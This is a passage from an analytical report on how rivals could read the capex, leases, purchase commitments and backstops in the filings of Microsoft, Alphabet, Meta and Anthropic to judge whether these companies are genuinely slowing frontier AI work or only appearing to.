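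A company could copy this maneuver to look restrained at a fairly low cost, mainly in lower free cash flow. Microsoft's calculation of free cash flow deducts the whole rent on an operating lease but not the principal repayments on a finance lease. Switching the $10 billion lease in the earlier example to an operating lease would take $10 billion off capex at once and reduce free cash flow by about $0.5 billion in the first year. Investors might notice eventually, but a lower capex forecast gets more attention on the day it is announced. The company could not do this very often, since its auditor would soon question why it kept extending the estimated lives of its buildings.

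### How long servers last

The assumed life of a server usually has no effect on capex. When a company buys a server, it records the whole price as capex. It then spreads that price over the server's useful life as depreciation, an annual expense that reduces profit. Depreciation on $60 billion of servers is $10 billion a year over six years and $12 billion a year over five, although the company has the same amount of computing in both cases.

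These were the companies' assumptions in their accounts for 2025, or for the year to June 2026 in Microsoft's case:

| Company | Assumed life of servers | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Five years for some, six for others | Shortened for some from six, January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Six years | Lengthened from four, January 2023 |
| Meta | Five and a half years | Lengthened from five, January 2025 |
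| Microsoft | Two to six years | Longest life raised from four to six, July 2022 |

Meta and Amazon changed their estimates of how long equipment would last in opposite directions in the same month. Amazon said it had shortened the estimated useful life of some equipment because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI.

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, accused the large technology companies of overstating their profits by depreciating their computing equipment over too many years. He argued that Nvidia's chips last only two to three years before newer ones displace them, and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate them over four to six years because the chips stay productive that long, and that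 chips it released in 2020 were still in heavy use.

Both sides can be right, because a developer may stop training its best model on a chip after two or three years and still use it to serve customers for several more. Depreciation depends on whether the chip earns enough in those later years to justify the electricity and space it takes up. During a shortage it probably does. On the July call, Hood pointed to prices in the spot market, where customers rent computing at short notice, as a sign of how scarce capacity was. But high use in a shortage is weak evidence of what a six-year-old chip will earn if supply catches up, so the dispute is mostly about future demand.

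In principle, these useful-life assumptions could help rivals work out how fast a company expects progress to be. A company that planned to slow down might replace its chips less often and assume they would last longer. But lengthening the assumed lives also raises profit immediately, so a company might do it for that reason alone. Shortening them is a more credible signal because it lowers profit, but it suggests faster progress rather than restraint. Amazon expected its January 2025 change to reduce that year's operating income by about $0.7 billion.

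Depreciation can mislead rivals who use it to estimate how many servers a company has. Extending the servers' assumed useful life from five years to six reduces annual depreciation by a sixth, even if the company keeps all of them running. Microsoft's depreciation rose 56% to $34.3 billion in fiscal 2026, but that total also includes buildings.

A company that rents many of its servers could report lower capex if it assumed a longer server life. A five-year lease on new servers covers 83% of a six-year life, so it is a finance lease, and Microsoft would include it in capex. With an assumed life of seven years, the same lease would cover 71% and could be an operating lease.

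### Higher component prices

About $25 billion of Microsoft's April forecast reflected higher prices for memory and other components, as 智远同学 noted, rather than extra computing. The price increases and the lease change together account for $40 billion, about a fifth of the forecast.

Higher prices also explain part of the near doubling in Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The 2026 figure included higher memory and storage costs, as 陆 (2026) noted in *微软最新财报出炉*. If those costs had made each server 20% more expensive, for example, Microsoft would have bought about 60% more servers than a year earlier, rather than almost twice as many.

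Rivals can follow market prices for memory, but they don't know what a large buyer pays under its own contracts. The $25 billion is also management's estimate of how much price increases added to Microsoft's expected spending. A company that wanted to hide faster expansion could attribute too much of a spending increase to prices, and outsiders would have trouble proving it wrong.

Better chips have the opposite effect. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in July that the company's Maia 200 chip delivered 30% more performance per dollar than the newest other hardware in its data centers. With gains like that, a company could hold its spending flat and still add more computing each year than the year before.

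Physical measures avoid both the price problem and the lease problem. Microsoft said it had added a gigawatt of capacity in April to June and was on track to roughly double its total in two years. It opened 31 data centers that quarter and reportedly added 24 in the next, which fits the late deliveries Microsoft described in October. Counts of data centers are a crude measure because one site may be many times larger than another. Gigawatts are more useful, since nearly every chip needs power wherever it sits and whoever owns it. But Microsoft gives these figures voluntarily and could stop at any time, and they don't appear in the audited accounts.

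### What auditors check

Deloitte, Microsoft's auditor since 1983, gave the company's fiscal 2026 accounts a clean opinion on July 29, the day of the earnings call. An auditor tests a sample of the evidence behind the figures. For capex, this typically means matching recorded purchases to invoices and deliveries, reading lease contracts, and repeating some of the company's calculations.

Rivals can rebuild most of Microsoft's headline capex figure, although it is not a line in the audited accounts. Cash paid for property and equipment is in the cash flow statement, and the value of new finance leases is in the notes. Rivals can also roughly check what Hood said about the mix of spending. The recorded cost of Microsoft's servers, network equipment and software rose by $83 billion during the year, which was 62% of the increase in all its property and equipment. The share Hood gave for short-lived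 assets on her calls had ranged from half to two-thirds.

Auditors can verify less about estimates. They check whether an assumption is reasonable given the company's experience and what similar companies do, and more than one assumption can meet that test. A useful life of five or six years is defensible for a server, so two companies with identical machines can report different profits and both get a clean opinion. The same goes for a building life of 15 or 25 years. Choosing the more convenient end of a reasonable range is not accounting fraud, though deliberately misclassifying a lease would be.

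US auditors must also describe the matters that required their most difficult judgments. Deloitte named two at Microsoft in 2026, revenue from customer contracts and uncertain tax positions. Asset lives and lease classification were not on Deloitte's list or on Microsoft's own list of critical accounting estimates, which covers estimates that are highly uncertain and could have a material effect. This doesn't mean that Deloitte ignored them. They may have mattered less to investors, since a lease costs the same however it is classified. But lease classification matters to a rival trying to detect a slowdown, because it changed Microsoft's forecast by $15 billion.

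An auditor does not examine why a company spent less, unless the reason affects the accounts. If Microsoft had canceled a data center to slow its frontier research, Deloitte would have checked whether Microsoft had recorded the cancellation costs correctly, but would have had no reason to confirm the motive.

The audit also comes about a year after the change lowered Microsoft's forecast. The annual report for fiscal 2026 still gave 15 years as the longest life for buildings, because the 25-year life took effect only on July 1. Deloitte will first give an opinion on a full year of accounts that use the new figure in the summer of 2027.

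## Chip purchase commitments and data-center leases

A server counts as capex when it arrives or when the company pays for it, but the company may have reserved it years before. Two disclosures cover part of that gap. Purchase commitments are contracts to buy goods or services later. Leases not yet commenced are signed leases on sites that the landlord has not handed over, and they stay off the balance sheet until the handover. A company that had decided to slow down would probably sign fewer of both well before its capex fell, so rivals might see the decision in these disclosures first.

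### Alphabet's trillion dollars

On its October 2026 earnings call, which Fitzgerald quotes, Alphabet said that at the end of September it had $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of "pre-commencement leases and other obligations". The sum, $1.08 trillion, is more than five times what Alphabet expected to spend on capital projects in 2026.

In its quarterly report, Alphabet (2026) put its purchase commitments at $811.0 billion at the end of June. That was close to $500 billion more than three months earlier, according to Shopifreaks' *Alphabet’s contracted future spending commitments reach $811B at the end of June* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

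Alphabet gives this total in management's discussion of the results. A note in the financial statements, *Commitments and Contingencies*, covers only contracts with more than a year to run, which came to $707.0 billion in June. At the end of 2025, the same note listed only $7.7 billion of content licenses. It now also covers supply and energy contracts, so a rival that compared the two figures without noticing the change would misread the trend. The location also matters because an auditor examines the notes once a year but does not audit management's discussion.

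The $924 billion covers several kinds of purchases. Most of it is probably for data center equipment and components, since long-term supply agreements made up the "significant majority" of the $707.0 billion in June. Those agreements also cover parts for inventory. Alphabet began selling systems built on its own AI chips, called TPUs, in 2026, and chips it buys to resell never enter its capex. Another company will use those chips, possibly to train a competing model. The total also includes content licenses and electricity contracts that run as late as 2054.

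Alphabet's $924 billion total also covers several years. The company said in July that it generally expected to fulfill its supply agreements and content licenses through 2030. If the total fell due evenly between October 2026 and the end of 2030, it would come to about $217 billion a year, only slightly more than the $195–205 billion of capex that Alphabet forecast for 2026. Alphabet could therefore honor every contract and keep its annual spending roughly flat. It may well spend much more, since it will place further orders, but the total doesn't prove that. A year-by-year schedule would be much more informative, but Alphabet does not publish one.

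From one quarter to the next, the total changes like this:

closing commitments = opening commitments + new contracts − deliveries − cancellations ± changes in prices and timing

Outsiders see only total commitments at the start and end of the quarter. If all of Alphabet's $51.4 billion of capex for July to September was already under contract at the end of June, its commitments would have fallen to about $760 billion had it signed nothing new. They rose to $924 billion, so on that assumption it must have added roughly $165 billion through new contracts or higher prices. Had Alphabet stopped ordering in July, the fall in commitments would have been public in October, while capex was still rising.

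However, commitments also fall when a company has already bought enough. Alphabet added nearly $500 billion in commitments in one quarter to secure several years of supply, so it could have gone a year without signing new ones and still expanded quickly.

The leases need a different adjustment. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that $130.5 billion of the $152 billion was for leases that had not begun, up from $85.2 billion in June. Sean (2026) reports in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* that these leases are mostly for data centers and energy infrastructure, start between 2026 and 2031, and last from one to 26 years. In July, Alphabet disclosed a $20 billion promise of capital to an unnamed private company, which may make up most of the rest.

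The lease figure is the undiscounted total of future rent. The 15-year, $10 billion lease in the earlier comparison of capex definitions would appear in this note as about $14 billion, but it would add nothing to Alphabet's capex.

### What the totals leave out

For contracts with variable terms, Alphabet counts only the minimum quantity and price, and it leaves out power agreements that have no fixed minimum. Options to buy more chips don't count either, because they cost nothing until the company uses them. An option to extend a lease counts only if the company is reasonably certain to use it. Orders that a company can cancel freely are not firm obligations, but Alphabet's total may include some, because it covers "open purchase orders" and Alphabet doesn't say how binding they are.

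A company could use these omissions to look restrained. If it replaced a firm five-year order with a one-year order and four options, its commitments would fall by about four-fifths even though its plans had not changed. It would have to pay more or wait longer for chips, since suppliers prefer buyers who commit. That would have been a serious drawback during the shortages of 2025 and 2026, but it would matter much less in a market with chips to spare.

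Companies are also hard to compare. Until 2021 the SEC required a standard table of contractual obligations, arranged by type and due date. Companies now describe their main cash commitments in their own formats.

Companies can also rent a lot of computing on short leases without it appearing in the usual figures. US accounting rules let a company keep leases of a year or less off its balance sheet. In June 2026 Alphabet signed a short-term lease with a fixed commitment of about $5.8 billion, which it reported separately from its other leases. Alphabet did not say what it was renting, but the commitment equals 13% of its capex for that quarter.

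Alphabet also provides backstops, which are promises to pay another company's data center rent if that company defaults. Sean found that signed backstops rose from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025 to $48.0 billion in September. Alphabet had promised a further $27.7 billion and had guaranteed $22.8 billion of purchases, mainly of power equipment. These contingent obligations totaled $98.5 billion, and the $1.08 trillion includes none of them. According to Now Finance's *Alphabet股價曾瀉逾13% AI風險敞口遠超1萬億美元*, Alphabet may also have to buy back AI chip systems from customers in some circumstances.

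Backstops would make it harder to infer restraint from these filings. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet can take over the lease for its own use. So if a smaller developer slowed down, lost revenue and could no longer pay its rent, Alphabet might take over its data center and gain capacity as a result.

### How a company gets out of a contract

These contracts are usually hard to leave because others have lent money based on them. Sean explains that a lender will finance a data center only if it believes someone will pay the rent for ten years or more. A tenant that could cancel at any time would give the lender little assurance of that.

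Alphabet's energy contracts generally have take-or-pay terms, which require the buyer to pay for a minimum quantity even if it uses less. A company that had committed to buy a million megawatt-hours a year at $60 each would owe $60 million a year even if it switched off its servers. Alphabet can end the contracts early by paying lump sums it calls "substantive termination fees", and it can also end some of its backstops with a termination payment.

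A tenant that no longer needs a building can often sublet it. If the rent is $100 million a year and a subtenant pays $90 million, the original tenant loses $10 million a year and usually remains liable if the subtenant stops paying. A company can also ask its landlord or chip supplier for a later delivery date. A deferral leaves total commitments about the same but moves some of them beyond the coming year. Rivals could look for this shift in the short-term portion of commitments, which was $200.7 billion of Alphabet's $811.0 billion in June. A deferral would be fairly weak evidence of restraint, because the company keeps its claim on the capacity.

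A canceled lease does not prove that the tenant gave anything up. The contract may allow the tenant to cancel without penalty if the landlord misses a deadline, and many data centers ran late in 2025 and 2026.

The cost of canceling a chip order or getting out of a data-center lease also depends on how many other companies are trying to do the same. In a shortage, a supplier can resell a canceled order quickly and may accept a small fee. If several large developers slowed down together, they would all be looking for subtenants at once, and few would find them. Canceling would therefore be most expensive during a joint slowdown, which the signatories of the pacing statements wanted to make possible.

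### Why paying to cancel would be persuasive

A company gives up little by lowering its spending forecast if it keeps its chip orders. If it cancels the orders, it loses the chips, and the more valuable they were to the company, the more convincing the cancellation is as evidence of restraint.

Suppose a company cancels a chip order and pays a $2 billion fee. If it means to slow down, it also gives up $3 billion it would have earned renting the chips to customers, so canceling costs it $5 billion. If it secretly means to race, the chips are worth $12 billion to it, so canceling costs $14 billion. Suppose also that in either case it would gain $8 billion from convincing rivals that it is slowing down. Rivals could then believe a cancellation, because only a company that meant to slow down would gain more than it lost by canceling.

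In general, the signal works when *F* + *S* < *B* < *F* + *R*, where *F* is the fee, *S* is the capacity's value to a company that is slowing, *R* is its value to one that is racing, and *B* is the benefit of being believed. A bigger fee does not always help. With a $6 billion fee, canceling would cost the honest company $9 billion, so it would keep its order. The fee would probably get more press coverage, but the lost chips do more to distinguish the two companies. The inequality also fails if *B* is much larger for a racer, as it might be if deceiving its rivals would let it win the whole market.

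Rivals would have to check that the company had not replaced what it canceled. It could cancel a chip order for its own data centers and rent the same chips from a cloud provider under a contract that counts as a service. Rivals would need to track purchase commitments, leases and backstops together over several quarters, and they would still miss cancellable contracts.

Large commitments make this kind of restraint expensive. In June, Alphabet had $200.7 billion of commitments due within a year, about as much as its capex forecast for 2026. Deciding that month to slow down would have saved it relatively little before mid-2027 unless it paid to leave some of its contracts. Alphabet does not disclose the fees, but if they averaged 10% of the $924 billion, leaving every contract would cost about $92 billion. Alphabet could cover that from the $242.5 billion of cash and marketable securities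 it held in June, but few other AI developers could raise that much.

A company that has signed chip purchase commitments or data-center leases still owes the money if it cuts its revenue plans, so it has a strong financial reason to use the chips. In July, the credit rating agency Moody's warned that capital spending plans could "threaten credit quality" at six companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. Alphabet warned investors that it might end up with "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy".

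A company that has committed to buying chips doesn't have to use them to build better models. Alphabet had $567.7 billion of contracted future revenue in September, according to Rijo, most of it presumably from cloud customers waiting for computing, and it could give them the chips instead. Commitments therefore make it much more expensive to cut total computing than to change what the computing is for. Shareholders might reasonably question a company that canceled orders to prove its restraint, because it would be giving up customer revenue as well as research.

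### The same orders in suppliers' accounts

A purchase commitment at one company is usually future revenue at another. Suppliers disclose contracted revenue they have not yet earned as "remaining performance obligations", and cloud companies often call a similar figure "backlog". Rivals can use these figures as a second source of information about an order, and sometimes they are the only source.

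OpenAI publishes no accounts, but some of its commitments are included in the figures reported by Oracle, which rents data centers to it. In September 2025 Oracle reported that its remaining performance obligations (contracted revenue it has yet to earn) had more than tripled to $455 billion, including a commitment from OpenAI worth $60 billion a year, according to S&P Global's *Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft charge ahead on AI capacity build-outs* (2025). If OpenAI canceled a large part of that commitment, Oracle's total should fall by more than its ordinary deliveries could explain.

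Small suppliers can be more revealing than large ones. Microsoft's $9.7 billion contract with IREN averages about $2 billion a year, barely 1% of Microsoft's capex forecast for 2026. Its cancellation would be hard to detect in Microsoft's accounts but very serious for IREN. An American company that loses a contract on which its business substantially depends must normally report the loss to the SEC within four business days, far sooner than its customer's next quarterly report.

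Suppliers also make it harder to fake a cancellation. A company might want rivals to think it had cancelled an order, but its supplier wants investors to think demand is strong. For the deception to work, the supplier would have to understate its backlog, which would hurt its share price and break the law.

The two sets of accounts still match only roughly. According to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*, the company's revenue backlog excludes contracts that customers can cancel and those of a year or less, so it omits many of the orders that a slowing customer would drop first. Suppliers don't have to name their customers, even one that provides more than 10% of revenue. Rivals can also count the same computing twice, once when a developer rents it from a cloud company and again when the cloud company orders the chips.

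Some customers are partly owned by their suppliers. Rijo noted that Alphabet's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a computing venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Alphabet holds a minority stake in Crux AI and has promised it $10.0 billion of backstops. The contract is therefore weaker evidence of outside demand than one with an unrelated customer paying with its own money.

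### Microsoft's canceled leases in 2025

The best-known case of a large technology company giving up data centers began on February 21, 2025, when analysts at the brokerage TD Cowen wrote that Microsoft had canceled US leases totaling "a couple of hundred" megawatts with at least two private operators. They based their note on channel checks, which are inquiries with landlords and other suppliers.

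Much of the note covered deals at an earlier stage. Microsoft had slowed the conversion of statements of qualification, which are preliminary agreements that almost always lead to a lease. Gizmodo's *Analysts Notice Microsoft Quietly Cancelling Data Center Leases* reports that the company had also allowed letters of intent for more than a gigawatt to expire, dropped several negotiations over sites of more than 100 megawatts each, and walked away from at least five parcels of land.

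The analysts first suggested that Microsoft might have too much capacity, though they stressed that this was only their reading. By the following Monday they were emphasizing that OpenAI, until recently tied to Microsoft for its computing, was turning to other providers such as Oracle. They now called the effect "net neutral for third-party data center demand". Vlastelica and Purnell (2025) reported both notes in *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says*. Shares in the European power equipment makers Schneider Electric and Siemens Energy still fell.

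Microsoft did not comment on the note but repeated that it would spend more than $80 billion on infrastructure in the fiscal year ending in June. It added that it might "strategically pace or adjust our infrastructure in some areas". Jordan Klein, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, thought it looked like business as usual and pointed out that many of the leases "were never officially signed", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft cancels up to 2GW of data center projects, says TD Cowen*.

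TD Cowen went further on March 26, writing that over six months Microsoft had walked away from more than two gigawatts of capacity in the United States and Europe that was "in process to be leased", and that in the last month it had also deferred and canceled existing leases. Keegan quotes this wording in *Microsoft cancels 2 gigawatts' worth of data centers, analysts say*. The wording matters because only signed leases belong in the accounts, so most of the two gigawatts could have disappeared without changing any figure in Microsoft's filings. By comparison, Amazon's cloud business added 3.8 gigawatts in the year to September 2025, according to S&P Global.

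After the second note, shares of the AI chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom fell about 5%, and those of the server maker Super Micro fell 9%, according to Bisnow's *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say*. Some of this may have had other causes, since the chairman of Alibaba had warned of a data center bubble earlier that week and President Trump announced new tariffs on the day of the note. Microsoft's own shares fell just over 1%.

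Other companies took over some of the capacity Microsoft gave up. Google acquired leases in Europe. Meta also took capacity, in Europe according to The Edge Malaysia's *Microsoft abandoned data centre projects* (2025) and in the United States according to Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*. OpenAI got its computing elsewhere. Microsoft did pull back, but this probably did little to slow frontier AI.

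In April Microsoft confirmed that it was slowing or pausing some early-stage projects, including a $1 billion plan in Ohio. At the end of that month, Hood told investors that she expected AI capacity to be short beyond June. Here is what Microsoft reported spending from the quarter of the two notes onward, including finance leases:

| Quarter | Capex ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 21.4 |
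| April–June 2025 | 24.2 |
| July–September 2025 | 34.9 |
| October–December 2025 | 37.5 |
| January–March 2026 | 31.9 |
| April–June 2026 | 41.0 |
| July–September 2026 | 45.2 |

Microsoft's quarterly spending more than doubled in 18 months, even though the last figure leaves out many building leases that it would previously have counted. The company paused construction on part of a Wisconsin campus in early 2025, but by that autumn it planned to open a data center in the state in 2026 and expand it to two gigawatts.

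In the spring of 2025, a rival would have been wrong to slow down in response to Microsoft's apparent restraint, even though the evidence for it was unusually good. Microsoft had canceled leases, abandoned land and made a public statement about pacing, and its executives were saying that spending growth would slow in the next fiscal year. But the data-center market was tight enough for Google and Meta to take over capacity Microsoft gave up, so leaving may have cost Microsoft very little. Outsiders don't know what it paid, if anything. A disclosed termination fee, with a stated reason and no replacement orders, would have been much better evidence than the cancellations alone.

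### Meta's data centers in Louisiana and Texas

A technology company can also have someone else pay for most of a data center built for it, usually through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns and finances a particular asset. Investors fund the vehicle, which builds the data center and rents it to the technology company. Developers, including Anthropic, use these vehicles for chips as well as buildings.

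Meta has a 20% stake in projects of this kind in Louisiana and Texas, which Fitzgerald expects to cost $41 billion. Meta's share of that cost is about $8.2 billion, and the other investors and lenders provide the rest. Meta will start paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029.

The projects stay off Meta's balance sheet only if Meta does not control them in the accounting sense. Under US rules, a company must include a project vehicle in its own accounts if the company directs the activities that most affect the vehicle's finances and bears a significant share of the gains or losses. Alphabet applies the same test to the data center companies it supports. It leaves them out because it concluded that it doesn't direct those activities, but it includes Intersect, an energy developer it bought in March 2026. The result depends on how the contracts divide decisions, so a company can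 have one project on its balance sheet and leave out another with the same tenant and the same chips.

Fitzgerald was unsure whether Meta's 20% would count as capex. Normally it would not, because money that a company pays into a venture outside its own accounts is an investment in that venture, while Meta's capex covers property, equipment and principal payments on finance leases. Assuming that Meta keeps the ventures off its books and treats the rent as an operating lease, the stages should appear as follows:

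| Stage | Where it appears in Meta's accounts | In Meta's capex? |
|---|---|---|
| Land and early construction, before a venture takes over | Property and equipment | Yes |
| Meta's payments into the ventures | Investments in other companies | No |
| Construction that other investors pay for | Not on the balance sheet | No |
| Lease signed, site not handed over | Lease note, as a lease not yet commenced | No |
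| Rent from 2028 and 2029 | Lease asset and liability, then an operating expense | No |
| Servers that Meta buys for the buildings | Property and equipment | Yes |

The lease note may greatly understate how long Meta expects to stay, because Meta would include the years after the initial term only if it were reasonably certain to extend. When Meta announced the Louisiana venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital in October 2025, it said the initial lease term was four years, with options to extend. If the rent were $2.7 billion a year, for example, the note would include $10.8 billion for those four years, while the 15 years that Meta might stay would cost $40.5 billion.

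The short lease term also lets Meta leave the campus. To reassure the investors, Meta guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation. If it leaves and the campus is worth less than agreed, it may have to make a payment, up to a cap. Meta could demonstrate restraint by leaving, but because the lease begins in 2029, it probably couldn't do so before 2033.

Moving a project into a vehicle would lower Meta's capex without delaying the data center, so a rival watching capex could easily mistake the move for a slowdown. The $32.8 billion from other investors is almost a quarter of Meta's capex forecast for 2026, although the ventures will spend it over several years. The main cost of using a vehicle is higher interest, since lenders usually charge a vehicle more than they would charge Meta directly.

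The reverse mistake is also possible. If Meta decided in 2027 to slow its frontier work, the ventures would probably finish the buildings anyway, because they would already have the money and the construction contracts. The decision would show up earlier in Meta's server orders. The $27 billion budget Meta announced for Louisiana covers buildings, power and cooling, so Meta will have to buy the servers separately and will need to order many of them before the campus opens. A rival that wanted to know whether Meta still planned to fill these buildings should therefore watch its purchase commitments in 2027 and 2028.

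## What AI developers' own filings show

Outsiders can't tell from Meta's purchase commitments whether the servers in its new data centers will train new models or answer customers' questions. A hyperscaler's capex can't show this either, because the company buys servers for both purposes and can move them from one to the other. The accounts of a company that sells little except AI can reveal more, because they usually separate research and development from cost of revenue, which is what the company spends on serving paying customers. If such a company slowed its frontier work while its business kept growing, its research costs should level off or fall while its cost of revenue kept rising.

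Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2 to add results for July to September. Capex would have been almost useless for judging the company's pace, because it rents most of its chips and buildings. In the first half of 2026, it spent $482 million on property and equipment, compared with $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

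### Research costs and serving costs

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first-half costs included $2.4 billion in cost of revenue for serving customers and $9.7 billion in computing and infrastructure for developing future models. On these figures, research would account for 80% of the combined total.

That share is wrong, because the $9.7 billion research figure can't all be computing. Anthropic's total computing and infrastructure expense for the half was $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). The research figure must include something else, most likely staff. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) puts personnel costs at $3.15 billion. Computing and personnel together come to $12.1 billion, the same as research and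 cost of revenue combined. The match may be partly a coincidence, since some employees work in sales, but it suggests that the research line includes most of the payroll.

A better estimate starts from total computing and subtracts the cost of serving customers:

research computing ≈ $8.945 billion − $2.4 billion ≈ $6.5 billion

This is 73% of the total, leaving 27% for customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, similarly put the customers' share at less than a third. Research's actual share would be higher than 73% if cost of revenue includes non-computing expenses such as customer support, and lower if Anthropic records the computing used by non-paying users as a marketing cost.

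The change over time is more useful to a rival than the level. Kahn reports that cost of revenue rose 135% in a year, so it was about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, when total computing was $2.334 billion. The same subtraction shows that research's share of computing rose from about 56% to 73%, and research computing grew fivefold in dollars. Anthropic was not slowing down in this period, but the period ended before the industry's statements about pacing in July and September 2026.

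A developer could make its research spending appear to fall by moving some of its computing costs into cost of revenue. Investors would probably dislike the resulting drop in gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic's gross margin was about 85%, and moving $1 billion out of research would reduce it to 79% without changing operating profit. Developers have more reason to do the opposite and count borderline costs as research, which makes selling AI look more profitable.

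### What the research line hides

Even an accurate research figure combines spending on work that speeds up frontier AI with spending on work that doesn't. Safety research uses the same chips as capabilities research, so a company could move a billion dollars of computing from one to the other without changing the total. US accounting rules generally require companies to expense research as they do it, so they report a failed training run at the same cost and in the same place as a successful one.

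Internal use of finished models is harder to classify. When Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write code for the next Claude, the computing is technically similar to serving customers, but its economic purpose is research. This use is also central to the automated AI development whose pace the July signatories wanted tools to control. A company could shrink its training runs, give the chips to AI agents doing research, and report the same research spending as before. To detect this, rivals would need a verified breakdown of how the company used its computing, which a standard income statement does not provide.

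Prices also distort the figures. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense rose 77%, from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.863 billion in the third, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a research firm that covers fast-growing companies. About $5.0 billion of the third-quarter expense was for short-term computing, which Anthropic said cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. If short-term computing cost twice as much, for example, and Anthropic used none in the second quarter, the amount of computing grew by only about a third.

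The distortion may soon reverse. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic plans to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity. Rivals looking for signs of restraint in 2027 should account for the possibility that Anthropic's expense will then fall, or grow much more slowly, while it trains larger models than before.

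### How much Anthropic has committed to spend

News reports gave very different totals for Anthropic's commitments, mostly because they included different items. Kahn reported at least $475 billion for cloud computing and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. A week later, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported about $895.4 billion.

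| Total | Filing | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $269 billion | October 26 | Cloud contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
| At least $389.9 billion | October 26 | The same, plus SpaceX |
| At least $475 billion | October 26 | The same, plus other cloud suppliers, such as Nscale and Lambda |
| Up to $750 billion | October 26 | The same, plus chip leases |
| About $895.4 billion | November 2 | All purchase commitments and leases, including short-term ones and some signed after September |

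Rijo (2026) reports the $269 billion figure in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. The next total is about $120.5 billion higher, which is the maximum value of Anthropic's deals with SpaceX according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

The increase from $475 billion to $750 billion may include money that Anthropic had not yet committed. One five-year equipment lease accounts for $125.2 billion of the increase. The remaining $150 billion matches the top of a $125 billion to $150 billion estimate for Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031. Global Data Center Hub points out that Anthropic left this estimate out of its table of commitments. Without the estimate, the October total would have been about $600 billion.

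Forlini's total of $542–567 billion includes the same estimate. The rest is $417 billion of contracts, which she dates to December 31, 2025. Anthropic must have signed most of them later, because on that date it had only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not begun.

By the end of June 2026, those two figures had reached $265.6 billion and $321.4 billion. Both had grown roughly five- or sixfold in six months, and agreements after June added about $245 billion more. The figures overlap with other measures in the prospectus, so a rival should track each one separately, not add them up. In the week between the two filings, Anthropic's stated commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

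These figures therefore gave competitors no sign that Anthropic had cut back after its chief executive called for a slower pace in September. They don't prove that it was speeding up its research either, because it was also short of computing power to serve customers.

Anthropic's commitments are easier to interpret than Alphabet's because they come with a rough schedule. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, about $447.5 billion before 2031, and almost all of the rest from 2031 to 2045. Computing cost Anthropic $9.863 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of about $39 billion. The payments due over the next 12 months are more than 75% higher than that rate. Accounting expenses and contractual payments don't match exactly, but Anthropic will probably have far more computing in 2027 than in 2026 even if it signs nothing new. Evidence of a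 slowdown that year would therefore have to come from how Anthropic uses its computing.

A decision to slow down would appear in new contracts before it appeared in expenses. Anthropic arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, and its strategy is to secure buildings early and wait to order the chips, which cost more. A slowdown might therefore first appear as new data centers opening on schedule with few new chip leases to fill them. A chip shortage or a wait for a better generation of chips would produce the same pattern.

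### Slowing down and the need to grow

Anthropic has promised suppliers money it has not yet earned. In a passage that Kahn quotes, it told investors that it must "grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash these commitments require. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, which is slightly less than the commitments due in the next 12 months. Those commitments rise to an average of about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Customers can mostly cut their usage at short notice, and at the end of September Anthropic had only $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

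Anthropic could survive a pause, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice its commitments for the next year. But a developer that slowed alone for several years would risk losing customers to better models while its computing bill kept rising. Some of Anthropic's funding also depends on growth. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Franzen notes that failing to meet certain obligations could also put Anthropic in default on other agreements.

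These contracts make Anthropic less likely to slow down alone, but they would also make a solo slowdown more convincing as a sign of restraint. A joint slowdown would cost Anthropic less, because customers would have no faster-improving competitor to switch to.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concluded that Anthropic would not pace its development alone. He wrote that it would admit outside evaluators but that "the rest needs to be across the industry". He thought its core business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and he understood the company to be claiming that it would lose to rivals if the plan failed.

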